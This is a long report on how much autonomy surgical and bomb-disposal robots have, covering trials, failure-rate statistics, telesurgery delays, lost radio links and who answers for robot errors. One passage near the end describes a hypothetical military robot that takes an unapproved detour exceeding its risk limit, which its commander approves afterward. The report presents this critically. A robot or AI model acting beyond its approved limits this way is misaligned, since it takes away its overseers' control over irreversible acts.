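*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) grades the autonomy of the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that about 86% of cleared robots are at level 1 and 6% are at level 3.

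*Surgery 4.0* rates some machines already used in hospitals at level 4, including lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone to fit an implant, and robots that aim radiation at a target in the brain. The table defines level 4 as requiring a complete procedure, but milling is only one step of a joint replacement. The rating therefore depends on whether one treats the step or the whole operation as the procedure. The older ten-level scale has the same problem.

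These machines all do something irreversible without a hand guiding them, so autonomy in surgery is not new. But the surgeon approves the plan first, the target stays still or the team fixes it in place, and the machine doesn't have to tell tissues apart. Organs in the abdomen, by contrast, move with each breath and change shape when an instrument touches them.

### How a gallbladder comes out

*Early learning curve changes in objective performance indicators during robotic cholecystectomy* divides a robotic gallbladder removal into seven steps.

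| Step | What the surgeon does | Can the surgeon undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lifts the gallbladder to expose the area beneath it | Usually |
| 2 | Frees it from scar tissue, if there is any | Not a cut into the bowel, which needs repair |
| 3 | Clears the tissue around the duct and the artery | Not a cut or burn in the main bile duct |
| 4 | Clips and cuts the duct | The clips, often; the cut, no |
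| 5 | Clips and cuts the artery | The clips, often; the cut, no |
| 6 | Separates the gallbladder from the liver | Not the cut itself, but the surgeon can usually treat bleeding or a leak at once |
| 7 | Takes the gallbladder out in a bag | Usually |

Before steps 4 and 5, the surgeon has to reach the "critical view of safety", in which the area is clear enough to show that only two tubes, the duct and the artery, run into the gallbladder. The cuts are easy, but identifying the tubes in step 3 takes skill.

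When something bleeds, the surgeon suctions away the blood, finds the source and seals it with electric current or a clip. The order matters because a clip placed blindly into a pool of blood can close the main bile duct.

If the anatomy is confusing or out of reach, the surgeon can switch to another method, a step called conversion. *Implementation of a Robotic Surgical Program With the Dexter Robotic Surgery System* reports two conversions in 59 gallbladder removals with a robot called Dexter, both to ordinary keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments. In one patient, the robot's arms collided and could not reach an inflamed gallbladder. In the other, the robot was working normally, but the team discovered a liver tumour and the young surgeon was advised to finish without the robot.

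How often surgeons switch to open surgery varies a good deal. In *Retrospective analysis of operative time and time to discharge*, they did so in 9 of 105 keyhole gallbladder removals and in none of 165 robotic ones. The study did not assign patients to a method at random, so the robotic group may have included fewer difficult cases.

### A robot that clips and cuts by itself

In 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) autonomously sewed bowel together in four live pigs through small incisions. It needed specially marked tissue and a highly controlled setting, and it followed a rigid plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

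*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed plan with a learned policy. The robot successfully carried out steps 4 and 5 of the gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training. The organs were outside the body, so there was no circulation or breathing.

SRT-H has two levels. The upper network processes a view of the scene and produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag that selects between them. The lower network turns the selected instruction into movements. When the flag is on, it receives the corrective instruction until the instruments are back in a position from which the task can continue.

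To train this behaviour, people deliberately put the instruments in bad positions and then demonstrated how to recover. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dataset of about 13,200 ordinary demonstrations and 5,200 recoveries, collected from 34 gallbladders. The large share of recoveries probably explains much of the result, since policies trained mainly on successes tend to recover badly.

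The robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science. A video on the *SRT-H* project page shows the clip applier reaching for the duct and the artery at once, which it could have clipped together if the upper network had not redirected it to one.

Kim and colleagues describe the eight runs as free of human intervention, meaning that nobody corrected the robot's movements. People still did other parts of the operation. They had already dissected the tissue to reach the critical view, so the robot began after the step in which a surgeon identifies the tubes. The procedure that Hansen and colleagues describe has 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts, and eight returns to a starting position. After each return, a person could load a new clip or change the instrument. A third robot arm stayed still and held the organ in place throughout.

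Before recording, the researchers also discarded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. This was reasonable for a first dataset, but it excluded the cases in which an experienced surgeon is most useful.

### Live animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues in Seoul trained a policy to remove the appendix and tested it in live rabbits. They attached small sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon's movements in four rabbits, which gave them 849 usable demonstrations. The policy then controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits, with one attempt in each. It had to grasp and lift the appendix, bring up a second instrument, and cut with electric current.

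The policy finished the task in three of the four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety program stopped one arm at the handover because its joints were in an awkward position, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four animals survived the following week. The researchers believe this was the first time a learned policy had used electrosurgery in a living animal.

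A surgeon placed the instruments, could take back control at any moment, and pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the policy was in. The policy could make the cut but relied on the surgeon for its timing. The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but its phase labels matched the surgeon's at only 24.6% of control steps, about what guessing among four phases would give. In an earlier simulation, replacing the correct phase with such software's estimate had reduced the share of runs that reached the tissue and closed on it safely from 81% to 25%.

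A surgical instrument has to pivot around the small hole where it enters the body, and pushing sideways there can tear tissue. While the policy controlled the robot, the shaft stayed within 0.84 mm of that point. All the readings above the 5 mm safety limit that day occurred while a person was steering the arms.

In other animal experiments, robots did assisting tasks. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues in which a robot using policies trained in simulation held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes experiments in Hefei, China, in which a robot held the camera in live pigs and followed the surgeon's instruments as the surgeon located and retrieved gauze pads. The surgeon could also move the camera with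 a handle. Steering a camera is a sensible job to automate early, because a bad view is easy to correct if the surgeon stops cutting.

Removing a tumour is much harder. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a complete tumour mass by itself. The first, in 2016, used rubber tumours in silicone pads. None of the three addressed how to track the tumour while the tissue deforms and the cut hides it.

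### Ten human eyes

In October 2025, a surgical robot called Polaris took part in cataract operations on ten patients. The first operation took place in El Salvador, according to Ophthalmology Management. The robot's maker, Horizon Surgical Systems, reported no adverse events, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery*. The surgeon Uday Devgan fully controlled the robot in five of the operations. In the other five, he controlled it for part of the operation and only supervised it for the rest, according to Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*. The device was still experimental and had no FDA approval.

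Cataract surgery suits a robot better than most operations do. The system holds the eye steady with one arm and combines a camera with a scanner that measures depth inside the eye. By June 2026, the company had added a second arm that works inside the eye and made the machine smaller.

Devgan is certain that an autonomous robot will outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career. He still expects a surgeon to supervise each operation, perhaps from thousands of miles away, and compares this to a Tesla on autopilot. Such supervision may be unreliable, because people are poor at watching cars that nearly always drive well, and surgeons in the still-image test often approved wrong cuts.

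### What eight successes can prove

Suppose a robot fails in a share *p* of operations, independently each time. The chance that it completes *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* successes, we can ask how large *p* could be before such a run became implausible, which by convention means less than 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For SRT-H's eight gallbladders, this gives 31%. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still succeed on all eight in about one test in 20.

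| Operations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To support a claim that its failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000, a robot would need to complete 2,995 operations in a row without a failure. If one operation failed, it would need about 4,740 in total. For a large number of operations without a failure, dividing 3 by that number gives approximately the upper limit on the failure rate.

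Based on the ten cataract operations, the limit is 26% for the robot with a surgeon in control at least part of the time. In only five of them was there any period when the surgeon just supervised, so the limit for that arrangement is 45%. The rabbit results are harder to interpret because the fourth attempt ended before the policy moved the robot. If that attempt is counted as a failure, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

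Counting tasks instead of operations doesn't lower the upper limit on the risk for a whole procedure. SRT-H completed 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders, or 136 in all, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.2% per task. At that rate, the risk of at least one failure in 17 tasks is still 31%. The robot made only 16 irreversible cuts, and 16 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17% per cut.

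These limits also assume that the test cases resemble the later patients. Suppose a robot never failed on normal anatomy but always failed on the 10% of organs that the researchers left out of the tests. It could complete 3,000 test operations without a failure and still injure one patient in ten once surgeons stopped excluding those organs.

Researchers can learn useful things without putting 3,000 patients at risk. SRT-H made roughly 48 corrections in eight runs, and researchers can learn a lot from events that common in a small trial. A hospital could likewise count how often a supervising surgeon had to step in. The software could also propose each cut while a surgeon operates as usual, and researchers could later compare its proposals with the surgeon's cuts. That would expose the software to bleeding and unusual anatomy without letting it touch a patient, although it would not test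 the robot's movements.

### When a surgeon-controlled robot breaks down

A robot can also fail mechanically, whether it or a surgeon makes the decisions. Surgeons have decades of experience with such failures. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* summarises early reports from individual hospitals, and *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pools studies of the da Vinci. The table includes both, along with the reports on da Vinci operations in the FDA's database and a study of another robot, the Senhance, in *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*.

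| Data | Malfunctions | Conversions to another method |
|---|---|---|
| Early hospital reports | 3% on average | 0.9%, after malfunctions |
| Pooled da Vinci studies | 0.1% for the robot, 0.4% for instruments | 0.09%, after malfunctions |
| FDA reports on the da Vinci, January 2015 to June 2025 | 0.42%, counting all reports | 0.02% |
| Senhance, 295 hysterectomies | 3.4% | 1%, mostly because of difficult anatomy |

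The FDA figures come from 66,651 reports and an estimated 15.9 million operations. They include 55 injuries and 3 deaths per 100,000 operations, although a report of a death does not show that the robot caused it. The database also seems to miss many events, since it contains about a quarter as many conversions per operation as the pooled studies found after malfunctions alone.

The rate of reported injuries and deaths was higher from 2007 to 2013, at about 83 per 100,000 operations, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. In 14.7% of the reports from 2000 to 2013, pieces of burnt or broken instruments fell into the patient. Instruments moved or activated unintentionally in 8.6%, and software or system errors occurred in 5%. Surgical teams restarted the system in 3.1% of the reported events and switched to non-robotic surgery in 7.3%.

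Malfunctions rarely injure patients, with a pooled rate of 0.01%, partly because someone is there to deal with them. At a conversion rate of 0.09%, malfunctions would have forced the team to finish by another method in about 2,800 of the 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025. An autonomous robot would have the same motors, cables and instruments, so even if its decisions were perfect, about 1 operation in 1,100 would need somebody who could complete it without the robot.

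Newer systems will probably need such help more often. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a gallbladder removal in a live pig with an experimental console. The robotic part of the operation lasted 32.5 minutes. During the operation, the robot stopped reporting its position for 3.7 minutes, a long time in a task that may have no safe state, and the team had to restart the software.

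### Surgery from a distance

In remote surgery, the surgeon steers the robot from another building, city or country. Any delay in seeing the instrument also delays the surgeon's corrections. An instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels about 3 mm during a 164-millisecond delay, which is more than the width of many small vessels.

*The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports that surgeons in Asia and the Middle East worked with that average delay over a round trip of 28,000 km. A signal in optical fibre takes about 140 milliseconds to travel that far, so better equipment could shorten the delay very little. For operations within China, *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* reports network, video processing and display delays that add up to about 80 milliseconds.

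*A Pilot Study of Telerobotic Radical Thyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer* cites a latency limit of 200 milliseconds for ideal conditions and 300 for acceptable ones. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, ask whether such clinical claims are too optimistic. A single threshold is a crude guide because surgeons can slow down to suit a steady delay, but a sudden change may catch them mid-movement. The task also matters, since cutting near an artery leaves less room for error than lifting the gallbladder.

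*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* reports a Chinese trial that randomly assigned 72 patients in five hospitals to remote or local surgery on the prostate or kidney. The trial tested whether remote surgery lowered the chance of success by more than ten percentage points, which is a useful but coarse question for a new technique. Even if surgery succeeded for all 36 patients in the remote group, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 8%.

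The network link may be a smaller problem than the equipment around it. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports a delay of only about 12 milliseconds across five remote operations, but in the first, a cable at the hospital came loose and the surgeon at the bedside took over. The Chinese thyroid team also stationed experienced surgeons at the bedside, and the Asia-to-Middle East team had a local surgeon who could take control but did not need to.

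Remote surgery can bring a specialist to a hospital that has none, but so far it has not removed the need for a surgeon in the room. An autonomous robot with a distant supervisor would also need one there, because if the connection failed, only the robot and the people in the room could treat the patient.

### Humanoids at the operating table

In July 2026, surgeons and engineers in San Diego reported that a humanoid robot had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. Surgeons teleoperated the robot throughout, so it was at level 1 on the surgical scale, like a da Vinci. The American College of Surgeons noted that a humanoid is attractive because it can hold instruments made for human hands and work in an ordinary operating room.

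The robot was a Unitree G1, a fairly cheap commercial model. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, measured a delay of 156 milliseconds between the surgeon's hand movement and the robot's, although the surgeon and robot were close together. When they commanded the instrument to draw a circle 80 mm across, it strayed from the line by about 10 mm. Purpose-built surgical robots are accurate to about 1 mm.

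In a training exercise that involved moving pegs on a board, 13 surgeons took an average of 560 seconds with the humanoid, 118 with a da Vinci and 878 with hand-held instruments. The hand-held instruments had unusual jointed tips, so the humanoid's advantage over them may not extend to the simpler ones that most surgeons know.

| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the surgeon steering the robot | 56 minutes | 32 minutes |
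| Times the team recalibrated or repositioned the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than three minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Complications | None of note | Some bleeding from the liver and a small bile leak |

The improvement in the second operation may reflect practice or an easier animal. Breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base shifted the points where the instruments entered the body, and large shifts forced the team to stop and recalibrate. The robot also overheated at times. The four people who completed a survey afterwards rated its readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5.

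No clip applier fitted the robot, so the team withdrew one of its arms and clipped the duct and the artery by hand. The humanoid did the dissection, whereas SRT-H had placed the clips alone and left the dissection to people. In the second pig, the team controlled the bleeding with suction and electric current.

They had agreed beforehand to stop using the robot if the animal became unstable, if they could no longer see or reach well enough to continue safely, or if the robot's limits prevented it from finishing. None of these happened in either operation, but surgeons who could have finished without the robot were in the room for both.

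## Bomb disposal: what the robot does and what the technician decides

Bomb technicians use robots so that nobody has to be near the device, whereas a surgical robot needs a surgeon nearby who can take over. If the robot can't do the job, a technician may have to walk up to the bomb. United Nations (2018) standards for improvised explosive devices, or home-made bombs, allow work by hand only as a last resort, with one person at a time in the danger area. A more capable robot can therefore save lives even if it makes no decisions.

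### A call-out step by step

Late one night in 2026, an employee at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany found a drone carrying an explosive device. Both runways closed and police sent in a robot, the Associated Press reported in *Drone with an explosive device found at a German airport* (2026). According to Gruener's *When a Drone Threat Becomes an EOD Problem* (2026), explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) technicians steered the robot to the drone, examined the device through the robot's cameras and used its arm to help remove the detonator. They had to judge whether the device was stable, whether moving it would set it off, and whether there were other devices. Investigators then confirmed that the device was harmless, according to Mint's *German police defuse explosive laden drone at Leipzig/Halle Airport, probe foreign involvement*.

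They had good reason to ask about other devices. A cargo plane that had aborted its landing hit another flying object about six kilometres away, according to The Citizen's *Explosive drone found near Ukrainian plane at German airport*.

The table divides a call-out into six steps. The middle column includes abilities that engineers have so far shown only in trials.

| Step | What the machine can do by itself | What the technician does |
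|---|---|---|
| Approach | Drive to a chosen point, climb stairs, open doors | Chooses the route and looks out for anything unusual |
| Inspect | Fly over the site and hold a position | Chooses what to look at and from where |
| Identify | Pick out people and objects of known types | Works out what an unfamiliar device is |
| Decide | Supply images and measurements | Chooses what to do, or to wait |
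| Act | Suggest arm movements | Commands or approves each movement |
| Confirm | Send back new images | Judges whether the danger is over |

Driving is the easiest step to automate. With NREC's *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, the operator clicks on a target and the robot plans a route and drives there. The operator can take control at any point. Stairs are harder, but *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes a tracked robot that went down a flight by itself in an underground robotics contest, after its operator confirmed that it could.

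Drones can make the first inspection much faster. In a US Air Force comparison, a backpack drone reached a simulated casualty site before a ground robot had covered half the distance, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force tests backpack drones to accelerate bomb disposal missions*. Small drones can't move or cut things, so the ground robot still has to follow if either is needed.

The technician's decision depends on the situation as well as the device. The United Nations standards put human life first. They also list protecting property, restoring normal activity and preserving evidence, and the importance of each varies. At an airport, a slower method might protect a parked aircraft but keep the runways closed for longer. The robot's cameras can't show which matters more, so the technician has to decide.

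### What the British trials automated

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested bomb disposal robots over four days in January 2025. ADS Group's *Dstl trials bomb disposal robots* (2025) lists the tasks. Robots opened and closed doors, negotiated stairs, inspected improvised devices and made them safe. Drones used AI to detect threats and people, which could help a team monitor its safety cordon. One robot was Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, according to Army Recognition's *UK Advances Ground Robotic Trials for Threat Detection and Bomb Disposal*.

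The published account describes only the door-opening and the drones' detection as autonomous. People probably directed the rest, since the account says threats were classified remotely and lists a lighter burden on the operator among the benefits. Dstl reported that the robots detected and defused bomb threats, but gave no success rates, times or number of attempts.

A newer trial focused on detection. Dstl and an army bomb disposal regiment spent several weeks in Essex testing drones on dozens of replica mines and other munitions, according to the UK government's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, published in April 2026. The drones sent sensor data to army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the munitions. The team also quickly retrained the AI to recognise new types. The government again published no detection or false-alarm rates,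 and it plans more trials before buying a system.

Militaries have recently been buying robots with better remote control. The US Navy and Marine Corps ordered 34 large T7 robots in January 2026 (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*). The T7 has several cameras, and vibrations in its controls give the operator a sense of touch. Britain is buying 50 of the smaller T4, which has similar touch feedback and fits into tighter spaces (DE&S, *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*).

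Official statements on human control are not very specific. The UK government's *Dstl assesses robotic systems in hazardous incident recovery trial* reports that some of the vehicles in a related trial with chemical and radiological hazards were autonomous, but operators could switch them to remote control. It sets no rule about human control. The United Nations standards come closer to a rule by leaving responsibility for managing all disposal matters with qualified experts. But a qualified expert could manage an operation in which a robot acts by itself, so this wording alone doesn't require a person to approve each act.

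### Why the decisions are hard to automate

The United Nations standards treat every disposal task as unique and advise against fixed drills so that operators think critically. Home-made bombs follow no manufacturing standard, unlike most munitions in the Essex trial's field. An AI model can learn a new type of mine from examples, but a robot may encounter a new type of home-made device before any examples are available.

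Unfamiliar objects are a problem for household robots too, but a bomb may be designed to mislead the robot. Bomb makers change their designs to get around countermeasures. According to the standards, they also watch disposal teams for patterns and weaknesses, and the team itself may be the target. A robot that always responds to the same appearance in the same way would give bomb makers a pattern to exploit. If many robots ran the same software, a trick that worked on one would probably work on the others.

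This also undermines statistical methods, such as KnowNo's, for deciding when a robot should ask for help, because a bomb maker can choose situations unlike the examples used to set the threshold. Bomb makers can deceive people too, but a technician who finds a device suspiciously simple can stop and look for a reason, using local intelligence that isn't in the camera image.

Training examples are scarce partly because teams keep them secret. The standards encourage organisations to share what they learn about devices, but some of that information is classified, and teams must protect their methods from publication. A developer would struggle to collect as many demonstrations of the right response to one kind of home-made bomb as Physical Intelligence collected for turning a sock inside out. Bomb-makers might also change the design before the developer had enough examples.

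In bomb disposal, a wrong act can't be undone, and a failed one may be hard to recognise because a device that is still dangerous may look the same as a safe one. Suppose a robot makes 95 of 100 devices safe, and a check afterwards catches four of the five failures. One of the 96 devices that pass the check is still dangerous. For that rate to fall to one in 1,000, the check could miss only about 2% of the robot's failures. By the formula used for surgical robots, the check would have to be tested on about 150 failures, and catch them all, to show that it was this good.

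A device can still be dangerous after it explodes, because the explosion may have been only partial. If an unexpected explosion happens during remote work, GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* advises the team to wait, look at the site with a drone or ground robot if it has one, and make a new plan.

*Behavior Trees in Industrial Applications* (2024) describes a mining robot for placing explosives in rock faces, each of which is different. The engineers ruled out full autonomy for safety reasons and let operators pause and resume the work at every step. The case for keeping a person available throughout is stronger in bomb disposal because a bomb, unlike mining explosives, may be designed to deceive the technician.

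The need for speed, a strong argument for autonomy in Auto GCAS, is also a weaker argument here. Technicians normally have to wait for a set period before approaching a device in person, so taking a few minutes to think usually does little harm. The standards allow shorter waits when time is crucial, for example to save a life. Even then, a robot that moves faster may help more than one that makes its own decisions.

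### Working through a camera

The technician's judgement is limited by what the robot's cameras show. Dunn (2024) reports in *New system seeks to upgrade explosive ordnance disposal robots, aid technicians* that US Air Force bomb robots relied on flat camera images and could not determine depth, so an operator could misjudge how far the gripper was from the device. The Air Force Research Laboratory was helping to refine an aid that uses infrared sensors and LED lights. An Air Force technician said it was cheaper than stereo cameras, easier to repair in the field and less vulnerable to jamming.

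Another problem is that a camera's limited field of view makes depth hard to judge. *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue robots, therefore adds a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. It also lets operators switch quickly between saved camera views, but every extra view takes attention. According to *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), an operator has to decide whether to move the robot, turn the camera, change views or pause to work out where things are.

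Fatigue probably makes these choices harder. NREC's engineers describe bomb robot operators as constantly on alert, and they automate the most tedious and tiring parts of the driving. This may leave operators more attention for the device, but it also makes them supervisors for part of the trip. *Attune* (2026) reviews research on operators who monitor robots through camera feeds for long periods, and finds that poor interfaces can increase their workload and draw their attention to the wrong things.

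The best evidence on operator aids comes from *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020). Six of the 12 participants had bomb disposal expertise, including three professional technicians. The other six had operated MIT's robot in a disaster-response contest. Working from another room, each participant used a two-armed robot to move a cylinder into a container, pull another cylinder out of a box while holding the box steady, and reach into a cabinet to press a button. They did every task twice with each of four methods.

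| Method | Speed | Unintended contact with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Move a small copy of the robot's arms, using camera images | Fastest on average | More than with suggestions |
| The same, with a 3D view added | Slower than with cameras alone | More than with suggestions |
| Position virtual hands on a screen and approve the planned movement | Slowest | More than with suggestions |
| Approve or change movements that the software suggests | Similar to direct control | Least |

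Both groups also reported less mental effort and a lower overall workload when the software made suggestions than with any other method. The bomb disposal group was slower than the other group at positioning virtual hands, but with suggestions there was no significant difference between them. This kind of aid could therefore help a team whose members trained on different equipment.

These results support automating arm movements more than automating decisions. The software had learned the tasks beforehand, and the operator could reject any movement. The researchers measured time, contact, grasps and workload, but these measures don't show how often operators would approve a bad suggestion. As the surgeons who accepted wrong cutting lines showed, approval can be a weak check, particularly if the technician can't see depth either.

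Adding the 3D view to direct control slowed people down without significantly improving accuracy, although they found the view informative. The researchers suspect that adjusting the view while moving the arms was too much work. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) cites an older bomb disposal experiment in which stereoscopic displays, which show each eye a slightly different image, made highly repetitive tasks easier regardless of the operator's experience. These displays may have worked better because they give a sense of depth without adding another view to adjust.

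Some aids reduce the need for precision instead of improving the view. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) describes a team that had to use a remotely operated robot to turn a valve beside a chemical reactor. A shock could have made the reactor explode. The team practised on a similar valve in another building. They gave the robot a semi-rigid rope to pull the lever, and the rope still worked if the arm was slightly out of position. They also fastened the tool to the gripper so it couldn't fall.

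### When the link drops

Better cameras and touch feedback are no help if the radio link fails. The robot then has to stop, go back or continue by itself.

| Response | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot does nothing new while nobody can see what it sees | It may stay out of range, and someone may have to fetch it |
| Back out | It returns over known ground to where the link worked | It may pull or knock the device if its arm is touching it |
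| Continue | It can finish a drive or a search | It may act on a plan that is out of date |

Stopping the robot when the connection drops is safer for people if the team has already cleared the area. The United Nations standards require a cordon and evacuation before any action on a device, or protective measures if evacuation is impossible. If everyone is out of range, an explosion beside a stationary robot may destroy the robot and nearby property without killing anyone. But if the robot never reconnects, a technician may have to approach in person, which the robot was meant to prevent.

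Documented examples of the other responses come mainly from tests outside bomb disposal. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the winning team in a US military research contest for underground robots programmed a legged robot to retrace its path until it reconnected. The robot kept exploring out of range only if it had been given a time budget for this. In *RCAMP* (2017), a robot that an operator had driven out of Wi-Fi coverage found its way to a strong signal and then continued to its goal.

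Other robots continue their task when they lose contact. In *Real-Time Remote Control via VR over Limited Wireless Connectivity* (2024), a robot that loses contact drives to its last known destination. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) reports a test in which engineers switched off the Wi-Fi just after a mining robot received its instruction. The robot finished setting down its legs, then waited for the network to return before reporting that it was done. Continuing without contact works well when engineers have planned the whole task, but much less well when the next movement depends on what the last one revealed.

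Robots can also extend the link by placing radio relays as they explore, as those in *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) do. The robot that went down the stairs turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all the relays it was carrying. The engineers had left the relays out of the software's model of the robot's shape. The robot was still in range, so the accident didn't affect the network.

Military planners may want a robot to take more initiative when it is cut off. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot carrying a wounded soldier through an area without communications. The robot takes an unapproved detour that exceeds its risk limit, and the commander approves it afterward. A commander can still call a robot back from a bad detour, but approval after a wrong act on a bomb would come too late.

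How a robot should respond to a lost link depends on what it is doing. If it is only driving, it can go back to where it last had a good signal, or continue if the technician allowed that beforehand. If its arm is touching the device, it should usually hold still, and it should never begin an irreversible act without a link. But holding still could be dangerous if the arm is supporting something, so before each contact the technician should decide how the robot will respond.

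The robot also needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. The CERBERUS robot counted consecutive failed test signals. Suppose a bomb robot sends one test signal every second and reacts after three consecutive failures. In those three seconds it could drive 1.5 metres at half a metre per second, or move its arm 15 centimetres at five centimetres per second. Reacting to a single failure would be safer for the arm, but if 5% of signals fail at random, the robot would react about every 20 seconds. Three consecutive failures would occur about once every 2.3 hours. The arm could therefore pause after one failure and resume when the signal returns, while the robot turns back only after three in a row.

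## Who answers for the outcome and what the rules require

A technician who sets off a bomb and a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct both have to answer for their decisions. If a robot working alone failed less often than any person at the same work, and adding a supervisor made its results slightly worse, there would be a performance case for letting it work unsupervised. Many people would still want somebody in charge, because they think a person should answer for acts that can kill.

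### Why a person might have to answer

In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, the surgeon Jacobs (2026) argues that patients must know who or what is operating on them and who is accountable if something goes wrong. An anaesthetised patient can't approve a change of plan, so agreeing to an operation partly means trusting a particular person to decide on changes. On this view, consent to surgery by a robot alone is incomplete, because the patient has not chosen anyone to make those decisions.

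Another reason for human supervision is that people can be held responsible. A careless surgeon can lose a lawsuit or a licence, which encourages surgeons to be careful. Nobody can punish a robot. An injured patient may also want an admission of fault and an explanation, as well as money. A surgeon can give reasons for a bad cut, even if memory makes them unreliable, but a robot's learned policy contains no written rules that would explain one.

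Finally, a person can refuse to act. A surgeon can decline to start an operation that the hospital wants for the revenue, and a technician can decline an order that would endanger bystanders. A robot does what its software makes it do, so whoever controls the software can use it without facing a refusal.

### Whether a company can answer instead

Opponents reply that the maker or the operating company can take responsibility. It can pay compensation that would bankrupt most supervisors and correct the fault in every robot it runs. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When software is at fault, that party is usually the company.

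Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, a company answers for how an approved car drives itself. A person in the car who may have to take over is immune from prosecution for its driving, and keeps that immunity for a set period after the car signals them to take control.

A company can also explain an accident, sometimes better than a witness could. Investigators used the car's records to reconstruct the Cruise crash to within a fraction of a second. But Cruise did not tell the regulator the next morning that its car had dragged a pedestrian, so good records help the public only if outsiders can get them.

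Companies seem less suited to obtaining consent and refusing to operate. A patient can't discuss the risks with a company, and a company that profits from each operation is poorly placed to refuse one. But neither job requires somebody to watch the robot throughout. A surgeon could examine the patient, explain the risks, decide whether the robot should operate, and answer questions afterwards. A person who can stop the robot is needed only for refusing to continue once the operation has begun.

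Requiring constant supervision could lead to more injuries. In the earlier hypothetical example, a robot failed in 1% of operations when working alone and 1.44% with a supervisor, which is 44 more failures over 10,000 operations. If the supervisor is there only to give people somebody to blame, 44 more patients are harmed for that purpose. For a robot this reliable, it seems better to name a person who authorises its use but has no power to steer it, though no robot that operates on soft tissue has yet been shown to be that reliable.

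### The moral crumple zone

A person can be officially in charge of a robot but have little control over what it does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

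One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and acted accordingly. Early accounts blamed them, although the panel was misleading.

The 2018 Uber crash partly fits the idea. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Unlike the staff at Three Mile Island, the operator could have prevented the harm by looking at the road. But Uber's decisions about braking, crew size and monitoring had made a lapse more likely and more dangerous, and the operator had the least influence over those decisions.

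A rule that requires a supervisor can make this problem worse. If hiring someone to sit beside a robot moves the blame away from the company, hiring that person may be cheaper than fixing the robot.

### What a supervisor needs first

It is fair to hold supervisors responsible only if they had enough time to act, enough information to see what was wrong, and enough authority to change what the robot did. The table applies this test to four cases from earlier in the report.

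| Supervisor | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's operator | Probably enough for someone watching the road, but not after the alarm | Probably enough for someone watching the road | Could brake and steer |
| Cruise's remote staff during the dragging | Too little, because the taxi was already moving | Saw the woman and heard the impact | None that could stop the pullover in time |
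| Waymo's worker at the school bus | Probably enough | Probably enough, since the software had flagged the bus | Could advise the car, which drove on after the wrong answer |
| A surgeon judging a cut from one still image | Enough | Probably too little | Could reject the cut |

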